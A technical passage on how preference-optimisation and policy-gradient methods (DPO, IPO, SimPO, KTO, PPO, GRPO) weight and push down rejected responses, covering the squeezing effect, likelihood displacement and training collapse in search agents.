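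Suppose two rejected responses have probabilities of 0.1 and 0.000001 at the start of training. DPO uses $\beta = 0.1$, and both responses have an advantage of −1 in a policy gradient on fresh samples.

| | Probability 0.1 | Probability 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO: appearances | Once per pass | Once per pass |
| DPO: weight at each appearance | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Policy gradient: appearances | Once in 10 draws | Once in a million draws |
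| Policy gradient: weight at each appearance | 1 | 1 |
| Policy gradient: average weight per draw | 0.1 | 0.000001 |

The ratio between the two columns can be compared across DPO and the policy gradient, but the absolute sizes of the weights can't, because they depend on the scale of the rewards and on the learning rate. DPO gives both responses equal weight, while the policy gradient gives the likely one 100,000 times more weight on average.

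This difference would disappear if PPO's loss ran on a fixed dataset. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) tried this in *KTO*, with a reward of +1 for every chosen response and −1 for every rejected one. An unlikely rejected response then appears once per pass and starts with a weight of 1, like any other. This offline PPO performed as well as DPO on six of seven models but fell behind on the largest, Llama-30B. It was also unstable and sensitive to its settings.

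### How slowly the weight fades

Training widens the margin, which reduces the weight. Dividing the margin by $\beta$ gives the gap between the two log-ratios in nats, the unit of natural logarithms. If the chosen response keeps its probability, a gap of $g$ nats means the rejected response has become $e^g$ times less likely. The table shows this for a rejected response that started with a probability of 0.1.

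| Gap in nats | Fall in the rejected response's probability | DPO weight, $\beta=0.1$ | Average policy-gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 22,000-fold | 0.027 | $5\times10^{-6}$ |
| 30 | $10^{13}$-fold | 0.0047 | $9\times10^{-15}$ |
| 50 | $5\times10^{21}$-fold | 0.0007 | $2\times10^{-23}$ |

At 30 nats the rejected response's probability is practically zero, yet DPO still pushes it down with about a tenth of the original weight. A 100-token response reaches this gap when each token's probability falls by only 26%.

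For wide margins, $\sigma(-m)$ is close to $e^{-m}$, so with the chosen response held fixed, DPO's weight is proportional to $\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)^{\beta}$. The policy gradient's average weight is proportional to the probability itself. If the probability falls tenfold, the policy gradient's average weight falls by 90%, but DPO's falls by only about 21% at $\beta=0.1$. A larger $\beta$ makes DPO's weight start higher and shrink faster as the gap grows. With $\beta=0.5$, it starts at 0.25 and is below one millionth at a gap of 30 nats.

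A wide gap also says nothing about the level of either probability. Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, point out that adding the same constant to both log-probabilities leaves the DPO loss unchanged. The loss is the same whether the chosen response has stayed level and the rejected one has fallen by 30 nats, or they have fallen by 20 and 50. They trace this to a hidden regulariser in the loss. For a single pair, their decomposition amounts to

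$$\beta\,\sigma(-m)=\frac{\beta}{2}-\beta\Big(\sigma(m)-\frac12\Big).$$

The constant $\beta/2$ pushes the chosen and rejected responses apart, and the other term pulls the gap between them back toward its value under the reference model. At a margin of 3 with $\beta=0.1$, the push is 0.05 and the pull is 0.0453, which leaves the 0.0047 in the table. The pull is always weaker than the push, so a pair never has a net upward effect on its own rejected response. The pull also acts only on the gap, so it can't restore a chosen response whose probability has fallen along with the rejected one's.

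### The "3D-properties" argument

Several papers reach a more alarming conclusion, that DPO's gradient explodes as the rejected response becomes unlikely. Feng, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO*, made an early version of the argument, without experiments. *3D-Properties* develops it furthest and names three properties of DPO training:

- a drastic drop in the likelihood of rejected responses, which moves much faster than that of chosen ones
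- degradation into response suppression, in which DPO gradually stops improving chosen responses and only pushes rejected ones down
- a dispersion effect on unseen responses, which gain probability as both labelled responses lose it.

Its derivation treats the two response probabilities as the variables. Write $p_w$ and $p_l$ for the policy's probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, and let $\alpha=\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)\big)^{\beta}$. The loss for the pair is then $\log\big(1+\alpha(p_l/p_w)^{\beta}\big)$, and its derivatives simplify to

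$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial p_w}=-\frac{\beta\,\sigma(-m)}{p_w},\qquad \frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial p_l}=\frac{\beta\,\sigma(-m)}{p_l}.$$

Dividing the second by the first gives $-p_w/p_l$, so the derivative for the rejected response is larger in magnitude whenever that response is less likely than the preferred one. At the start of training, with $p_w=0.1$ and $p_l=0.000001$, the two derivatives have magnitudes of 0.5 and 50,000. This ratio is the paper's explanation, in its first corollary, for the drastic drop.

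The second corollary takes $p_l$ to zero. For $\beta<1$,

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial p_w}\to-\alpha\beta\,p_w^{-\beta-1}\,p_l^{\,\beta}\to 0,\qquad \frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial p_l}\to\alpha\beta\,p_w^{-\beta}\,p_l^{\,\beta-1}\to\infty.$$

The paper attributes the degradation to the derivative for the chosen response vanishing while the one for the rejected response diverges. According to its third corollary, the two responses often share tokens, so the chosen response's probability tends to fall with the rejected one's when its own gradient is too small to prevent this. Because probabilities sum to one, the total probability of other responses must rise by the same amount.

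A toy model with 4 prompts and 10 possible responses illustrates the argument. A small three-layer network outputs a probability for each response. Four responses serve as chosen ones, four as rejected ones, and two never appear in the preference data. The chosen and rejected responses each start with a probability of 0.12. During 500 epochs of DPO, the probabilities of the chosen responses first rise while those of the rejected responses fall. Later, the probabilities of the chosen responses fall too, and those of the unseen responses rise. Meanwhile, the derivative of the loss with respect to the rejected probability grows sharply.

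*3D-Properties* also varied the starting probabilities, using 0.12 to represent on-policy responses and 0.02 to represent off-policy ones. When the chosen and rejected responses both started at 0.12, the probability of the optimal response rose to a peak of about 0.6, with little dispersion. This is a mild test of out-of-distribution negatives, since a response with probability 0.02 still appears about once in 50 samples. *3D-Properties* acknowledges that its toy model exaggerates the effects, because it trains on the same few pairs hundreds of times, whereas DPO runs on language models typically make a single pass over the data.

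According to the paper, reward-model training escapes all three properties. The derivatives of the reward model's loss with respect to the two rewards are

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}}}{\partial r_w}=-\sigma(r_l-r_w),\qquad\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}}}{\partial r_l}=\sigma(r_l-r_w),$$

which are equal in size and never exceed 1. *3D-Properties* presents this balance as a reason why methods with a reward model do better.

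### Where the explosion comes from

The comparison uses different kinds of variable for the two methods. It differentiates the DPO loss with respect to probabilities and the reward model's loss with respect to rewards, but in DPO the counterpart of a reward is a log-probability. Since $\partial\mathcal{L}/\partial\log p=p\,\partial\mathcal{L}/\partial p$, the DPO derivatives become

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial\log p_w}=-\beta\,\sigma(-m),\qquad\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial\log p_l}=\beta\,\sigma(-m).$$

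These derivatives are equal in size, never exceed $\beta$, and approach zero as the rejected response's probability does. In the example with derivatives of 0.5 and 50,000, both have size 0.05 here. The derivatives with respect to the implicit reward $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ are $\mp\sigma(-m)$, the same formula as for a reward model. Derivatives can also grow without limit in reward-model training. If each reward is written as $r=\beta\log u$ with $\beta<1$, the derivative with respect to $u_l$, for the rejected response, is $\beta\,\sigma(r_l-r_w)/u_l$, which does so as $u_l$ approaches zero.

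The choice of variable doesn't change how gradient descent updates the network's weights, as long as the derivative is taken all the way to those weights. The rejected response's contribution can be written as $\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta/\pi_\theta$, which equals the gradient of the log-probability, $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$. *InfoPO* (2025) uses the first form and concludes that the contribution becomes extremely large as $\pi_\theta$ approaches zero, but the numerator shrinks too, because $\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta=\pi_\theta\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$.

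That gradient is bounded at the network's output. A language model computes a score, called a logit, for every token and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function. For a token with probability $p$, the derivative of the log-probability is $1-p$ with respect to its own logit and $-p_j$ with respect to the logit of any other token $j$, so no derivative exceeds 1 in size. *3D-Properties* does this calculation in an appendix and acknowledges that the token-level gradients of the chosen and rejected responses have the same scale. It claims that the three properties still affect whole responses but doesn't derive how.

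A real but finite asymmetry remains. The factor $1-p$ is close to 1 for a token of probability 0.000001 and only 0.01 for a token of probability 0.99. A rejected response full of unlikely tokens can therefore have a larger gradient than a chosen response whose tokens already have high probability under the policy. In *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) often found the rejected response's gradient to be larger in their experiments.

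*3D-Properties* plots growing derivatives for both a toy model and a language model, but these plots are weak evidence of instability. The plotted quantity, $\beta\sigma(-m)/p_l$, almost inevitably rises when training successfully lowers $p_l$.

The diverging derivative is not enough to make the chosen response's probability fall, as a simple case shows. Suppose the policy has a separate, freely adjustable logit for every response to a prompt. The softmax terms in the two log-probability gradients cancel, so a DPO step raises the chosen response's logit, lowers the rejected response's by the same amount, and leaves all others unchanged. The chosen response then gains probability at every step, however small $p_l$ is, even though $\partial\mathcal{L}/\partial p_l$ still diverges. The late fall in the chosen responses' probability in the toy model must therefore involve something this policy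 lacks, most plausibly network weights shared across prompts and responses.

### What still separates a policy from a reward model

DPO and reward-model training thus have the same loss and the same balanced gradient. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) prove a broader equivalence in *Generalized Preference Optimization*. For a family of losses on the gap between log-ratios, the best policy is the one that KL-penalised reinforcement learning would produce from a reward model trained with the same loss. But this equivalence concerns the optimum, and the two methods can still behave differently during training.

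Unlike a reward model's scores, a policy's probabilities must sum to one. If a reward model lowers both scores in a pair by 2, their ranking doesn't change, and lowering the scores of all responses to a prompt by the same amount doesn't change the optimal policy either. If a policy lowers both log-probabilities by 2, each response becomes about seven times less likely. Two responses with a combined probability of 0.2 would then have 0.027, and the other 0.173 would go to unlabelled responses.

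The other is that responses share parameters, so a step meant for one response also moves the other. Reward models share parameters as well, but there a common drift in the scores of a pair is mostly harmless. Yuan and colleagues work out the effect for DPO. With $g_w$ and $g_l$ for the gradients of the two log-probabilities, a small step changes them by approximately

$$\Delta\log p_w\approx C\big(\lVert g_w\rVert^2-g_w\!\cdot g_l\big),\qquad \Delta\log p_l\approx C\big(g_w\!\cdot g_l-\lVert g_l\rVert^2\big),$$

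where $C$ is the learning rate times $\beta\sigma(-m)$. The gap between the two always widens or stays the same. The chosen response nevertheless falls if the gradients overlap so much that $g_w\!\cdot g_l$ exceeds $\lVert g_w\rVert^2$. This happens most easily when the rejected response has the larger gradient, and in that case the rejected response falls faster as well. These formulas account for the drastic drop and the failing chosen response without any infinite derivative.

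Yuan and colleagues tested the effect of overlap between chosen and rejected answers by training GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of tweets. When the answers were the single words "Positive" and "Negative", the chosen answer's log-probability rose. When both answers continued with the same words, it fell, and it fell further when the shared ending was longer. Token-level gradients pointed in opposing directions for the two contrasting words and were closely aligned for the identical words. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) also derives that the chosen response can lose probability when the two responses are similar.

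Even with equal weights, the chosen and rejected halves of the update can have different effects. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, measured whether each half moved a model toward the answers it would give at the end of training. With Pythia-2.8B, on prompts like those in the training data, the chosen half produced most of this movement and the rejected half had no clear effect on it. On related prompts from another dataset, the rejected half moved the model away from its final answers early in training and toward them later. A gradient weight therefore measures how strongly the update pushes on a response, but not how that push changes the model's other outputs.

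### IPO, SLiC, SimPO and KTO

Other direct methods also contrast good and bad responses but weigh the negative sample differently. Identity preference optimization (IPO) replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared one. Sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC) uses a hinge loss, which falls to zero once the chosen response is far enough ahead. Simple preference optimization (SimPO) drops the reference model and averages log-probabilities over tokens. Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) needs only individual responses marked as desirable or undesirable, not pairs.

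With $g=m/\beta$ for the gap between the two log-ratios, the losses are:

| Method | Loss | Weight pushing the rejected response down |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | $-\log\sigma(\beta g)$ | $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta g)$ |
| IPO | $\big(g-\tfrac{1}{2\beta}\big)^2$ | $\tfrac{1}{\beta}-2g$ |
| SLiC | $\max(0,\ \delta-\log p_w+\log p_l)-\eta\log p_w$ | 1 if $\log p_w-\log p_l<\delta$, otherwise 0 |
| SimPO | $-\log\sigma(u)$, with $u=\tfrac{\beta}{\lvert y_w\rvert}\log p_w-\tfrac{\beta}{\lvert y_l\rvert}\log p_l-\gamma$ | $\tfrac{\beta}{\lvert y_l\rvert}\,\sigma(-u)$ |
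| KTO, undesirable response | $\lambda-\lambda\,\sigma(s)$, with $s=\beta\,(z_0-\ell_{\pi_\theta}(x,y_l))$ | $\lambda\beta\,\sigma(s)\,\sigma(-s)$ |

In these formulas, $\lvert y\rvert$ is the length of a response in tokens, and $\delta$, $\eta$, $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ are constants that the developer sets. KTO's $z_0$ estimates how far the policy has drifted from the reference model. It is zero at the start, and no gradient passes through it.

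A worked example shows which methods distinguish a likely rejected response from an unlikely one. Suppose training is just beginning and every response has 100 tokens. The chosen response and the likely rejected response both have an average log-probability of −1 per token, and the unlikely rejected response averages −3. Let $\beta=0.1$ for DPO, IPO and KTO, with $\lambda=1$ for KTO. Let $\delta=5$ for SLiC, and $\beta=2$ and $\gamma=1$ for SimPO.

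| Method | Likely negative | Unlikely negative | As the rejected response keeps falling |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.05 | 0.05 | Fades but never stops |
| IPO | 10 | 10 | Reaches zero, then pushes upward |
| SLiC | 1 | 0 | Stays at 1, then stops |
| SimPO | 0.015 | 0.00095 | Fades but never stops |
| KTO | 0.025 | 0.025 | Fades but never stops |

The weights can be usefully compared only within a row, because developers set the learning rate separately for each method. Ethayarajh and colleagues, for instance, recommend a rate for KTO that is 2 to 10 times DPO's. The three methods with a reference model give both negatives the same weight. SLiC and SimPO compare the policy's actual probabilities, so they give little or no weight to a rejected response that is already far less likely than the chosen one. The weight isn't reduced in this way when the chosen response is equally unlikely, as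 it may be if another model wrote both.

*3D-Properties* extends its argument to SimPO and finds that the derivative with respect to the rejected probability diverges when $\beta$ is smaller than the response's length in tokens, as it usually is. This threshold, too, disappears when the derivative is taken with respect to log-probability. The weight is then proportional to $p_l^{\,\beta/\lvert y_l\rvert}$ for small $p_l$ and tends to zero at any length, but very slowly. In the example, a tenfold fall in the whole response's probability reduces the weight by only about 5%.

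IPO is the only one of the five losses that can narrow the gap between the chosen and rejected responses as well as widen it. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) says IPO sets the same target margin, 1/2, for every pair. With $\beta=0.1$, the target is a gap of 5 nats, or a probability ratio of about 150, even if the rejected response is gibberish. Once the gap exceeds the target, IPO raises the probability of the rejected response and lowers that of the chosen one. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) explains that this keeps log-ratios near those of the reference model, which DPO's loss does not ensure. This protection depends on the implementation, however, and Yuan and colleagues note that the popular library TRL averages IPO's log-probabilities over tokens. The 5-nat limit then applies to the average token, so two 100-token responses can move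 500 nats apart before IPO stops widening the gap.

KTO differs from DPO mainly when a negative has become more likely. If an undesirable response's log-probability has risen by 30 nats and $z_0$ is still zero, KTO's weight is 0.0045, the same as after a fall of 30 nats. If a rejected response's log-probability has risen by 30 nats relative to the chosen one's, DPO's weight is 0.095, close to its maximum. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that an example's contribution to KTO's gradient approaches zero for very large rises and falls, provided the gradient of the log-probability stays bounded. They see this mainly as protection against wrong labels, though it could also make KTO ignore hard examples that are labelled correctly.

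They also trained a 7-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback, a preference dataset, after replacing KTO's S-shaped function with a straight line, so that every response kept a constant weight. The score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, fell from 52.6 to 6.1. A DPO-like logarithmic version scored 43.2. The change affected both desirable and undesirable responses, so the collapse can't be attributed to the negatives alone, but it agrees with what Rafailov and colleagues saw when they removed DPO's weight.

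Among losses whose push fades or stops, the exact shape seems to matter less. Tang and colleagues compared six such losses on a summarisation task, including the logistic loss of DPO, the squared loss of IPO and a hinge loss like SLiC's but applied to log-ratios. All six gave similar curves of quality against distance from the reference model, with similar peaks. The best $\beta$ differed, at around 1 for the squared loss and around 10 for most of the others. A fair comparison between these methods therefore has to tune $\beta$ separately for each, or it may attribute to the loss a difference that comes from the strength of regularisation.

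## Where the probability goes when a response is pushed down

The probabilities a policy assigns to the possible responses to a prompt sum to one, so any probability a rejected response loses goes to other responses. Neither the DPO loss nor the PPO objective specifies which ones. Which responses gain depends on the softmax function at the network's output and on the weights that different responses share.

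### The softmax update

Write $z_j$ for the logit of token $j$, so that the token's probability is $\pi_j=e^{z_j}/\sum_k e^{z_k}$. Pushing token $i$ down means taking a gradient step that lowers $\log\pi_i$. If the logits are freely adjustable and the step size is $\eta$, the step is

$$\Delta z_i=-\eta\,(1-\pi_i),\qquad \Delta z_j=\eta\,\pi_j\quad\text{for every }j\neq i.$$

The penalised token's logit falls, and every other token's logit rises in proportion to its own current probability. A token whose logit rises can still lose probability if other logits rise more.

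| | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.01 |
| After a step against the third | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.002 |
| After a step against the first | 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.011 |

The step against the third token lowers that token's probability by only 0.008 but lowers the second token's by 0.075, and the first token's probability rises by the sum of the two. The same thing happens when the third token is even rarer. If it starts at one in a million and the second at 0.30, the same step still raises the first from 0.70 to 0.78, and almost all of that increase comes from the second.

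For a small step, the log-probability of any other token $j$ changes by approximately

$$\Delta\log\pi_j\approx\eta\,(\pi_i+\pi_j-S),\qquad S=\sum_k\pi_k^2.$$

$S$ is the average probability of a token drawn from the distribution, 0.574 in the example. Any other token gains probability if the sum of its probability and the penalised token's is greater than $S$. When the penalised token is very unlikely, only tokens with a probability above $S$ gain, which in a lopsided distribution usually means only the most likely token. When the penalised token is the most likely one, every other token gains, because $S$ can't exceed the largest probability. Penalising unlikely tokens therefore tends to concentrate the distribution, while penalising the most likely token spreads it out.

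### The squeezing effect in DPO

Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, call this concentration the squeezing effect. For a single softmax, they prove that a training step against one output always lowers that output's probability and raises that of the most likely other output. The effect is stronger when the distribution is more peaked and when the penalised output is less likely. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reproduced the effect in a softmax with no language model. Pushing down an already unlikely output caused extreme concentration, and updating nearly stopped.

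DPO lowers the probability of the rejected response and raises that of the chosen one at the same time. Where the two responses share the same preceding text, the softmax terms of the upward and downward pushes cancel, and only the logits of the two competing tokens move. After the responses diverge, the terms no longer cancel, because each later token of the rejected response is pushed down in a context that the chosen response never reaches. If the responses differ from the first token, this applies to every rejected token except the first. Because the model uses the same weights in every context, these updates also affect its predictions elsewhere, including when it generates its own answers.

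Ren and Sutherland looked for the effect in Pythia models of 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters and in two small Qwen1.5 models. They trained the models on 5,000 preference pairs and regularly measured the log-probability of several kinds of response to 500 of the prompts, including the chosen and rejected responses, paraphrases of both, and unrelated text. None of these gained probability during DPO. The rejected responses fell faster than their paraphrases, and paraphrases of the chosen responses fell more slowly than paraphrases of the rejected ones, although the models had not trained on any paraphrases.

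To find where the probability went, Ren and Sutherland recorded the log-probability of the model's most likely token at each position in each chosen response. The total for this "greedy" response rose from −113 to −63 within eight epochs of DPO. Supervised fine-tuning trains directly on the chosen response, yet it had raised that response's log-probability only from −130 to −90.

The greedy total measures how peaked the next-token distributions are when the preceding text at each position comes from the chosen response. Because of that fixed context, it is not the log-probability of an answer the model would write. For a 100-token response, the rise would mean that the top token's typical probability had gone from 0.32 to 0.53.

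The same researchers also tested whether the low probability of the rejected responses was the cause. They first raised that probability by supervised fine-tuning on both the chosen and rejected responses, then ran DPO as before. The greedy total rose more slowly, and the probabilities of the other responses fell more slowly. This supports their explanation, although the extra fine-tuning may have changed the model in other ways.

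Eight epochs is much longer than a typical DPO run, but *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) reports that a significant share of chosen responses had already become far less likely after one epoch.

### Likelihood displacement and similar responses

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) coined the term "likelihood displacement" for when the preferred responses' average log-probability falls while the preference loss improves. They call it benign if the probability goes to equally good responses and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones, such as responses with the opposite meaning.

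Earlier work had attributed the effect to long responses, large datasets or limited model capacity. Razin and colleagues removed the first two factors by training on one prompt at a time, with single-token answers. The model had to agree or disagree with the statement in each prompt. After a round of supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers, they ran DPO on one randomly chosen prompt and repeated this with ten prompts. The table gives the preferred token's average probability before training and at its lowest point.

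| Model | Preference | Preferred token's probability | Opposed tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | Yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | No, Never, Maybe |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | None of note |

The size of a fall in probability does not reliably indicate how harmful it is. Llama-3-8B's largest fall was benign, because the probability moved to other spellings of "yes". Catastrophic falls occurred when the preferred and rejected tokens had similar meanings.

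The squeezing effect can't explain these results by itself. Both one-token answers follow the same prompt, so with freely adjustable logits the preferred token would have gained. But a language model's logits aren't freely adjustable. The network computes one vector $h$ for the text so far, the hidden embedding, and each token $v$ has its own vector $W_v$, the unembedding. The token's logit is the inner product of the two. A DPO step moves $h$ in the direction $W_{y^+}-W_{y^-}$, where $y^+$ is the preferred token and $y^-$ the rejected one. Every token's logit then changes by an amount proportional to

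$$\langle W_v,\;W_{y^+}-W_{y^-}\rangle.$$

Suppose unembeddings were single numbers on a scale from refusal to agreement, with Never at −2, No at −1 and Yes at +1. Preferring No over Never gives a direction of −1 − (−2) = +1. A unit step in that direction changes the logits by −2 for Never, −1 for No and +1 for Yes. No gains on Never, which lowers the loss, but Yes gains on both. In practice, training also adjusts the unembeddings directly, which helps the preferred token, so the result depends on which effect is larger.

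For longer responses, the hidden embeddings matter as well. Razin and colleagues summarise their role in the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, score:

$$\mathrm{CHES}_x(y^+,y^-)=\Big\langle\sum_{k}h_{x,y^+_{<k}},\;\sum_{k'}h_{x,y^-_{<k'}}\Big\rangle-\Big\lVert\sum_{k}h_{x,y^+_{<k}}\Big\rVert^2.$$

Here $h_{x,y_{<k}}$ is the hidden embedding just before the $k$-th token of response $y$. The first term measures how much the two responses' embeddings overlap, and the second subtracts the preferred response's overlap with itself. The formula has the same structure as Yuan and colleagues' condition, which says that the preferred response's probability falls when $g_w\!\cdot g_l$ exceeds $\lVert g_w\rVert^2$. The CHES score replaces the gradients with sums of hidden embeddings, which take a single forward pass to compute.

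The theorem behind the score multiplies each inner product by a coefficient between −2 and 2 that depends on the model's next-token probabilities. These coefficients were mostly positive in practice, so the score sets them all to 1. As a result, the score does not account for how unlikely the rejected response is.

The score still predicted displacement well. Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in the UltraFeedback dataset by CHES score and took five subsets of 512 pairs, from lowest to highest scores. DPO reduced the preferred responses' log-probability more on higher-scoring subsets, in exact order of score, and increased it on the lowest-scoring ones. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict displacement. In high-scoring pairs, the rejected response was often longer than the preferred one, because the hidden embeddings of different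 responses nearly always have positive inner products, and a longer response adds more of them to the score.

In the most worrying result, safety training made models refuse fewer unsafe requests. Razin and colleagues took two chat models that already refused most unsafe requests and tried to make them refuse more. Each model wrote two responses to each unsafe prompt, and a judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not. They then trained each model with DPO on the resulting pairs, with refusals preferred. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Refusal rates fell similarly on held-out prompts.

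For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, and a reward model had picked the better one. Such a pair resembles preferring "No" over "Never", because pushing down one refusal also pushes down similar ones. The refusal rate fell after training only on pairs of refusals, and also after training only on pairs of non-refusals. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the drop in refusals.

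Each model had written both responses in every pair, so out-of-distribution negatives did not cause this failure. DPO on human-labeled responses from other models raised the likelihood of the preferred responses and did not reduce refusals. Those pairs also differed from the self-generated ones in how clearly the two responses contrasted, so the comparison doesn't show that off-policy data are safer. However, sampling from the policy is not enough to prevent displacement when the paired responses are too similar.

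### Policy gradients displace probability too

In a policy gradient on fresh samples, a sampled token $y$ with advantage $A$ changes the logits in the direction $A\,(e_y-\pi)$, where $e_y$ is 1 for the sampled token and 0 for all others. For a rejected token, DPO's direction is $-\beta\sigma(-m)\,(e_y-\pi)$. Only the scalar multiplying $(e_y-\pi)$ differs, and neither scalar shrinks because the token is unlikely. If a policy with probabilities of 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01 samples the third token, and its advantage is −1, a unit step changes the probabilities to the same 0.78, 0.22 and 0.002 as before.

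However, this happens in only one draw out of a hundred, and the other draws largely undo the side effect. Suppose the first two tokens earn a reward of 1 and the third earns 0. With an exact baseline, the average advantage is zero, so the softmax terms cancel across draws and the expected change in each logit is $\eta\,\pi_jA_j$. A step along this average moves the second token's probability from 0.29 to 0.289. Offline DPO does not average over the policy's own draws in this way.

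*Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the push on another token's logit as proportional to the error token's probability times the other token's probability. This is correct for the error token's contribution averaged over samples, but the push from a single sampled error is proportional to the other token's probability alone. Ren and Sutherland's remark that PPO automatically avoids large negative gradients on unlikely outputs also holds only on average.

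A long response also tends to contain several rare tokens. If tokens with a probability below 1% together hold 1% of the probability at each position, a 1,000-token response will contain about ten of them. If the response fails, GRPO pushes all ten down with nearly full force.

Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, measured how pushing down incorrect responses affects correct ones. For each mathematics question, they sampled eight responses, made one GRPO update, recorded the change in the correct responses' log-probability, and reset the model. Some correct responses gained very little probability, and others lost some. Deng and colleagues call both outcomes lazy likelihood displacement. Without the negative samples, correct responses gained much more on most questions, though with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B they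 gained more on some questions when the negatives were included.

Their explanation extends the theorem behind the CHES score to groups of responses. A wrong response reduces the gain in a correct response's probability when their hidden embeddings are similar, and the effect was worst for wrong responses that were nearly right. In one example, the question was how many primes below 30 are odd. The wrong response listed the primes correctly but left 29 out of the final set and answered 8 instead of 9. GRPO penalised every token in that response, including the correct list.

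GRPO's scaling makes this worse when failures are rare. If seven of eight responses are correct, dividing by the group's standard deviation gives each correct response an advantage of 0.38 and the wrong one −2.65.

To check the mechanism, Deng and colleagues removed the penalty from the tokens that were harmful according to their theory. Correct responses then gained more probability than under standard GRPO for every question. Removing the penalty from the same number of random tokens helped only modestly.

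Dropping negatives altogether did not improve accuracy over a full training run. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 39.84% on five mathematics benchmarks without negatives and 41.14% with ordinary GRPO. About half of this gap comes from one of the 30 problems on AIME 2024, so it is weak evidence that negatives help. The result does suggest that larger immediate gains for correct responses need not produce a better model.

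### Displacement in search agents

Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, found a more severe version in models that answer questions using a search engine. Such a model writes a query, reads the retrieved documents, and then searches again or answers. The researchers trained base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 with 3 and 7 billion parameters, and all four models collapsed within 300 steps.

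The likelihood of correct responses began to fall well before the reward did. It stayed flat at first, then declined slowly from about step 60 to step 120, while the reward rose throughout. After step 120 the likelihood dropped sharply, the gradients exploded and the reward fell. In single-update tests on checkpoints from steps 120 to 140, correct responses lost likelihood on more than half of the questions.

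Two features of the task encourage this. Many wrong answers begin well, and by step 140 about 60% of them opened with a correct search, which GRPO penalised along with the rest. The retrieved documents are also text that the model did not write, and the model assigns lower probabilities to its own continuations after reading them. Low probability enlarges the push, because the squared length of the vector $e_y-\pi$ is

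$$\lVert e_y-\pi\rVert^2=1-2\pi_y+S.$$

The squared norm of the gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to the logits is close to 0 when the model was almost certain to write that token, and close to 2 when the token was unlikely and the model was almost certain to write a different one. Deng and colleagues describe a spiral in which falling likelihood enlarges the negative gradients, which reduce likelihood further.

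In these agents, entropy rose sharply before the collapse and the models began to write random tokens, so the probability spread out instead of collecting on the tokens that were already most likely. Likelihood displacement is therefore different from squeezing. Correct responses can lose probability while the distribution spreads out, as it did here, or while it becomes more peaked, as in Ren and Sutherland's DPO runs.

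Penalising any drop in the likelihood of responses with a non-negative advantage stopped the collapse in all four models. In the 3B instruction-tuned model, a weak version of the penalty only delayed the collapse from about step 200 to step 220. This is good evidence that declining likelihood contributes to the collapse, but not that it is the only cause. The penalty also keeps the policy close to its previous version, which could stabilise training whatever caused the collapse.

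### Training on negatives alone

In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) found that a model trained only on negative samples can perform well, which suggests that such samples do not always squeeze or displace probability in harmful ways. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 mathematics problems, with eight fresh responses per problem at each step. One version learned only from correct responses and another only from incorrect ones. The table gives the percentage of problems each version solved in one attempt and at least once in 256 attempts.

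| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Correct responses only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Incorrect responses only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |

On MATH, training on incorrect responses alone nearly matched the single-attempt accuracy of PPO and GRPO, and the model could still solve almost every problem given enough attempts, as it could before training. Training on correct responses alone reduced that ability. The AIME results show the same pattern but are less reliable, because each problem is worth 3.3 points. Entropy stayed close to the untrained model's when training used only incorrect responses and fell quickly when it used only correct ones.

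The softmax update explains why this can work. Fresh negative samples are often among the model's likelier outputs, and pushing down the likeliest token raises the probability of every alternative, with larger logit increases for those that were already more probable. Nearly certain tokens, such as routine grammar, hardly change because the push on their own logit is proportional to $1-\pi$. Once the model stops making a mistake, the mistake no longer appears in its samples, so the push against it ends without any special rule.

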